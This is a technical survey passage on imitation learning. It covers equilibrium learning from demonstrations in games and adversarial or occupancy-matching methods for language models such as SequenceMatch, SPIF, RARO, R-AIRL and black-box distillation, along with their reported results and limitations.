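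A finite C isn't enough either. In the guard game C is 1, because the visitor's best response to the expert guard is to stay in the street, yet the recordings don't show what to do in the yard. In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) attribute this problem to deviations that would fail against the experts but succeed against the learners. Their coefficient C_max therefore includes best responses to every possible policy. Climbing is a best response to a guard who ignores intruders, so C_max is infinite here.

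In some games, any method that uses only recordings provably needs at least about C_max/ε² samples to reduce exploitability to ε. Cloning needs at most about C_max²/ε², ignoring other factors, so no other method using only recordings can improve the dependence on ε. The remaining option is to collect different recordings, which in the guard example means having people climb the fence while the expert guard responds. Knowing when there are enough of these is hard because C_max is difficult to calculate even for a small grid.

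If the recordings cover every state, MALICE, an algorithm by Tang and colleagues, removes the factor 1/β from the regret bound. It gives more weight to recorded states that a deviation would make common. But it has to account for every possible deviation, and a player with two actions in each of 20 states has 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion).

### Asking the experts about deviations

Another remedy is to ask the experts what they would do after a deviation. Tang and colleagues propose BLADES, a version of DAgger that requests labels under every possible deviation and so has the same computational problem as MALICE. They leave practical versions of both to future work. Three algorithms from the two papers on learning equilibria avoid going through every deviation:

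| Algorithm | How it finds states to ask about | Queries needed | Increase if ε is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL-BRO | An oracle supplies the best response to the current learner | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times |
| MURMAIL | An opponent seeks states where learner and expert differ | 1/ε⁸ | 256 times |
| MAIL-WARM | An exploring player tries to reach every state at every step | 1/ε² | 4 times |

MAIL-WARM keeps one expert in play and trains the other player to reach each state in turn, without using the game's real rewards. It then records how the expert responds to a mixture of these exploring policies and clones those responses. The guarantee needs on the order of H⁷S³A³/ε² queries, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For the guard game with ε = 1, that is about 5 billion queries, although one about the yard would be enough. The formula covers the worst case, so it is little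 help in estimating how many queries an easy game needs.

Freihaut and colleagues ran experiments on the game from their impossibility proof, varying how well the demonstrations covered deviations. Cloning failed when C was infinite, while MURMAIL still reduced exploitability. When C was finite, cloning could need less expert data than MURMAIL. The later paper added a race between two players on a three-by-three grid. There, cloning's exploitability stayed roughly constant as the data grew, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL to reduce exploitability. These games are small enough to list every state. None of the learners trained against a discriminator, so the evidence that GAIL itself fails comes from the proofs.

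The algorithms also differ in which policy acts in dangerous situations during training. In MAIL-WARM, the expert plays against an exploring opponent that deviates from the demonstrations. In MURMAIL, the partly trained learner acts, as in DAgger, while the opponent searches for its weaknesses.

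## Language models trained to match demonstrations

A language model can also learn a policy from demonstrations, in this case texts written by people or other models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action as the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Adding that token to the text gives the next state. A special token ends the text and leads to an absorbing state.

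### Text as a decision process

Most engineers train language models on demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning. The model receives the start of a demonstrated text and learns to give the next token a high probability. This is behavioural cloning, because each example pairs a state the demonstrator reached with the action they took there. Sun and van der Schaar show that, as in control, supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL divergence, while adversarial training with the AIRL reward minimises reverse KL divergence.

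Errors compound in a language model as they do on a robot, because the model has to continue its own text. If each token has a 0.001 probability of being one the demonstrator would never write there, 39 per cent of 500-token texts will contain at least one such token.

Practice is easier for a language model than for a robot. The transitions are known exactly, since adding "blue" to "the sky is" always gives "the sky is blue". The model can also generate thousands of texts without damaging anything, as long as nobody acts on them. But a token normally stays in every later state, so one token that the demonstrator would never write keeps the model outside the demonstrator's support until the text ends.

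A language model can reach a given text only by writing its tokens in order, which removes much of what made occupancy matching work on other tasks. A robot can reach the same state by many routes, so it can return to recorded states after straying. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) shows that, with only one route to each text, matching occupancy measures under forward KL reduces to ordinary next-token training with more weight on earlier tokens. TV-AIL's success in the trap problem doesn't carry over either. It found the right action in unrecorded states because that action led back to recorded ones, but no continuation of an unrecorded text appears in the recordings. An unrestricted discriminator would score all these continuations equally, so a useful one has to generalise from recorded texts to similar ones.

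### Unfamiliar prefixes and unfamiliar prompts

A language model's state consists of the prompt, which a user supplies, and the prefix, which is the text the model has written so far. Training can reach unfamiliar prefixes by letting the model write, and a discriminator can then score the results. The model has no influence over the prompt, so generating text from the training prompts never produces a new prompt.

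Suppose the demonstrations are a bank's replies to questions about accounts. During training on these questions, the model may begin a reply badly and learn to avoid or repair such beginnings. However, its training never includes a message asking how much of a medicine is safe to take. The model could match the bank's staff exactly on every account question and still give any answer to that message, just as the robot's objective didn't determine what it would do on the shelf below the ledge.

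### A language model with a backspace

Cundy and Ermon's method, SequenceMatch, lets the model recover from an unfamiliar prefix by adding a backspace action that deletes the last token. Suppose the first token of a text is wrong and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Without the backspace, the model spends all its discounted time on state-action pairs that the demonstrator never produces. If it deletes the token immediately and then writes what the demonstrator would, it spends 19 per cent of its discounted time on such pairs.

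The method minimises the χ² divergence between the demonstrator's occupancy measure and an equal mixture of the demonstrator's and the model's, as LS-IQ does. Twice this divergence equals

max over r of: E_E[r] − E_π[r] − ¼ · ( E_E[r²] + E_π[r²] )

where E_E and E_π are averages for the demonstrator and the model. The best reward has the same form as in Dually Regularized AIL, but without the cut-off at −1 and 1, so it is −2 outside the demonstrator's support.

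SequenceMatch needs no separate discriminator. A language model already computes a score ℓ(a | s) for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Cundy and Ermon express the reward through the same scores:

r(s, a) = ℓ(a | s) − γV(s′), with V(s) = log Σₐ exp ℓ(a | s)

Here s′ is the text after the action, and V measures how good its continuations are. Rearranging the equation gives the score of an action as its reward plus γV(s′). A token that leads to a text with poor continuations therefore gets a low score, and the backspace gets a high score when the shorter text has better continuations. An entropy term keeps the choices partly random.

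Ordinary texts contain no deletions, so Cundy and Ermon insert random tokens into some of the recorded texts, each followed by a backspace, to make the demonstrations include recoveries from mistakes. DART adds noise to an expert's actions for the same purpose.

Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned Llama-2-7b, which is small and old by current standards, and used MAUVE to measure how closely the distribution of its texts resembled that of human texts. SequenceMatch scored 0.91 and ordinary next-token training 0.85. Adding a backspace to ordinary training gave 0.84, so the backspace didn't help without the new objective. A simpler method that penalises repetition scored 0.89. On arithmetic problems, models trained with SequenceMatch answered 85 to 90 per cent correctly, but only 60 per cent with Jensen-Shannon, the divergence in GAIL, in place of the χ² divergence. For long texts, each SequenceMatch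 training step took more than five times as long as an ordinary one.

Cundy and Ermon also tested recovery directly, by inserting wrong digits at the start of four arithmetic answers. The model deleted the wrong digits every time. They report that it then reached the correct answer in three cases, but two of the four final answers they print are wrong (one is 4417 instead of 4407). In prose, the model usually deleted a random word added to the end of a prompt. But when the word "operations" followed "A recount is not automatic", the model kept it and went on to quote an "operations manager".

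These tests measure behaviour after unfamiliar prefixes, but the planted errors were similar to the random insertions used in training, so the tests are weak evidence about fluent mistakes, such as a plausible false statement. The arithmetic questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so they don't test unfamiliar prompts.

### Whole responses as single actions

In self-play fine-tuning, known as SPIN, a model writes its own responses to the training prompts and then learns to favour the demonstrated responses over these. The improved model writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that this is a form of adversarial imitation in which the model also plays the part of the discriminator. For a prompt x and a whole response y, the reward is

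r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_k(y | x) )

where π_k is the model from the previous round and β is a constant.

Nothing in SPIN limits this reward. Li and colleagues add a χ² regulariser, (c/2) · (E_E[r²] + E_π[r²]), under which the best reward lies between −1/c and 1/c. Their algorithm, SPIF, then minimises

½ · E_E[ (r − 1/c)² ] + ½ · E_{π_k}[ (r + 1/c)² ]

plus a term that keeps the new model close to the previous one. If β and c are both 1, the target is to make each demonstrated response about 2.7 times as probable as before and each of the model's own responses 2.7 times less probable. The two targets cancel for a response that is equally common in both sets.

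The limit makes training steadier. Under SPIN, the size of the gradients fell from around 10,000 to around 0.0001, while under SPIF it mostly stayed between 10 and 100. But with the limit, a disastrous response gets the same reward, −1/c, as any harmless response that the demonstrator would never give.

Li and colleagues treat the whole response as one action, taken in a state that consists only of the prompt. The model can't influence the next prompt, so no action leads to a later state. The analysis therefore leaves out compounding error, even though errors still compound in the text because the model writes it token by token. A single reward for the whole response also doesn't show which token went wrong. In the problems Xu and colleagues set up so that actions didn't affect later states, occupancy matching had no clear advantage over cloning, so any advantage here probably comes from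 how the network generalises or how stable the training is.

The table shows average accuracy on four standard benchmarks after three rounds of training on 50,000 demonstrated conversations.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

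SPIF's advantage over fine-tuning is consistent but small, between 0.7 and 1.8 points. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense. Their prompts differ from the training conversations, but average accuracy doesn't measure how a model responds to requests unlike any demonstration.

### Reasoning that nobody demonstrated

Expert answers to hard questions are easy to find, but they often omit the reasoning behind them. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train a model to write out its reasoning and then an answer, using only the experts' answers as demonstrations. Their method, RARO, uses the same network as both the policy, which writes the answers, and a critic. The critic reads a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and either picks which is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for picking correctly,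 and the policy earns one when the critic picks the policy's answer. A tie earns each a fixed fraction of the full reward. Without ties, a critic facing two equally good answers could only guess, and the policy's reward would be random.

Cai and colleagues compared RARO with other methods that use no automatic checker. RARO scored 13.7 points higher on a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, and 8.2 points higher on mathematics problems. In poetry writing, its win rate against expert poems, as judged by GPT-5, was 19.1 points higher. All three figures are averages on the kinds of task RARO trained on.

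The critic is not given the reasoning, so the demonstrations constrain the reasoning only through the answer. Each reasoning step is a prefix with no counterpart in the demonstrations. Two models that give the same answers get the same reward from the critic, even if only one reasons soundly. However, RARO penalises the policy for moving too far from a reference model, which indirectly limits its reasoning.

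Other demonstrations include the expert's reasoning. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a discriminator trained to separate the expert's text from the model's may learn to recognise style instead of good reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, labels a model's solution as good if its final answer matches the expert's. The bad examples are the model's other solutions and expert solutions with errors inserted. A solution is therefore not labelled bad just because its style differs from the expert's, but faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer is labelled good.

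R-AIRL comes in three versions, which score only the last token, every fifteenth token or every token. Fanconi and colleagues tested them with three models on three sets of questions. The best version beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent for fine-tuning. Scoring only the last token was the best of the three in seven combinations and scoring every token in only one, although scoring every token should give the most guidance about unfamiliar prefixes. The learned reward could also locate the step where a solution first went wrong, with up to 86.1 per cent accuracy. This tests how the reward treats bad prefixes more directly than the final scores do, but it doesn't show that the model recovers from them. The final scores are for held-out questions from the same three sets, so they too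 measure average quality on familiar kinds of prompt.

### Learning from a teacher's responses

The demonstrator may itself be a language model. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Companies that sell access to a model usually provide only its text, not its token probabilities. *SODA* (2026) describes fine-tuning on that text as the standard method in such cases.

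Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, propose generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which works much like GAIL. A discriminator gives each whole response a score D. For a teacher's response y_T and a student's response y_S to the same prompt, its loss is

−log σ( D(y_T) − D(y_S) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^{−z})

The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and falls to 0.13 if the teacher's score is 2 points higher. The student generates eight responses to each prompt, and training makes the ones with above-average scores more likely.

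The discriminator has to keep learning as the student changes. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student began writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 training steps, although the teacher's averaged 329. The frozen discriminator had been trained only on the student's earlier responses, so its scores for such long ones were extrapolations. When both networks kept training, the student didn't start writing such long responses, even over thousands of steps.

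Training the discriminator only on the student's latest responses causes another problem. Suppose a student stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. Its latest responses then contain few invented facts, so the discriminator gets little training on them, even though the student could start inventing facts again. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by taking half of each training batch from a store of 4,096 recent comparisons. This improved average quality over GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge. But the store covers only about 16 of several hundred training steps, so the discriminator can still go without training on a failure that disappears for longer than that.

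### Prompts from other sources

Ye and colleagues trained on prompts from one collection of conversations and also tested on three others. GPT-4o rated each response and a reference answer from 1 to 10. The score is the response's rating as a percentage of the sum of the two ratings, so 50 means they were rated equally.

| Student | Prompts | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
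| Qwen2.5-7B | training source | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | other sources | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | training source | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | other sources | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | training source | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | other sources | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

Fine-tuning helped little or not at all on prompts from other sources, while GAD kept more than half of its improvement. Practising on its own responses therefore seems to have helped the student on new prompts, though the objective doesn't guarantee this.

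However, the scores don't measure similarity to the teacher. The 14B student scored higher than the teacher on the other sources, at 51.0 against 49.8. GAD's responses were longer than those from fine-tuning, which may have raised their scores. Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison for Qwen2.5-7B with three judges, averaging over all four collections. GAD's lead over fine-tuning was 1.9 points with one judge but only 0.5 and 0.1 with the other two.

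The other collections also consist of ordinary instructions and questions that are new to the student. They contain 832 prompts in total, so the test could easily miss a dangerous response to one kind of prompt in a thousand, and if one did occur, it would barely change the average score. Because the teacher is a model, an engineer could generate responses to many more kinds of prompt and add them to the demonstrations, but somebody would still have to think of those prompts before a user did.
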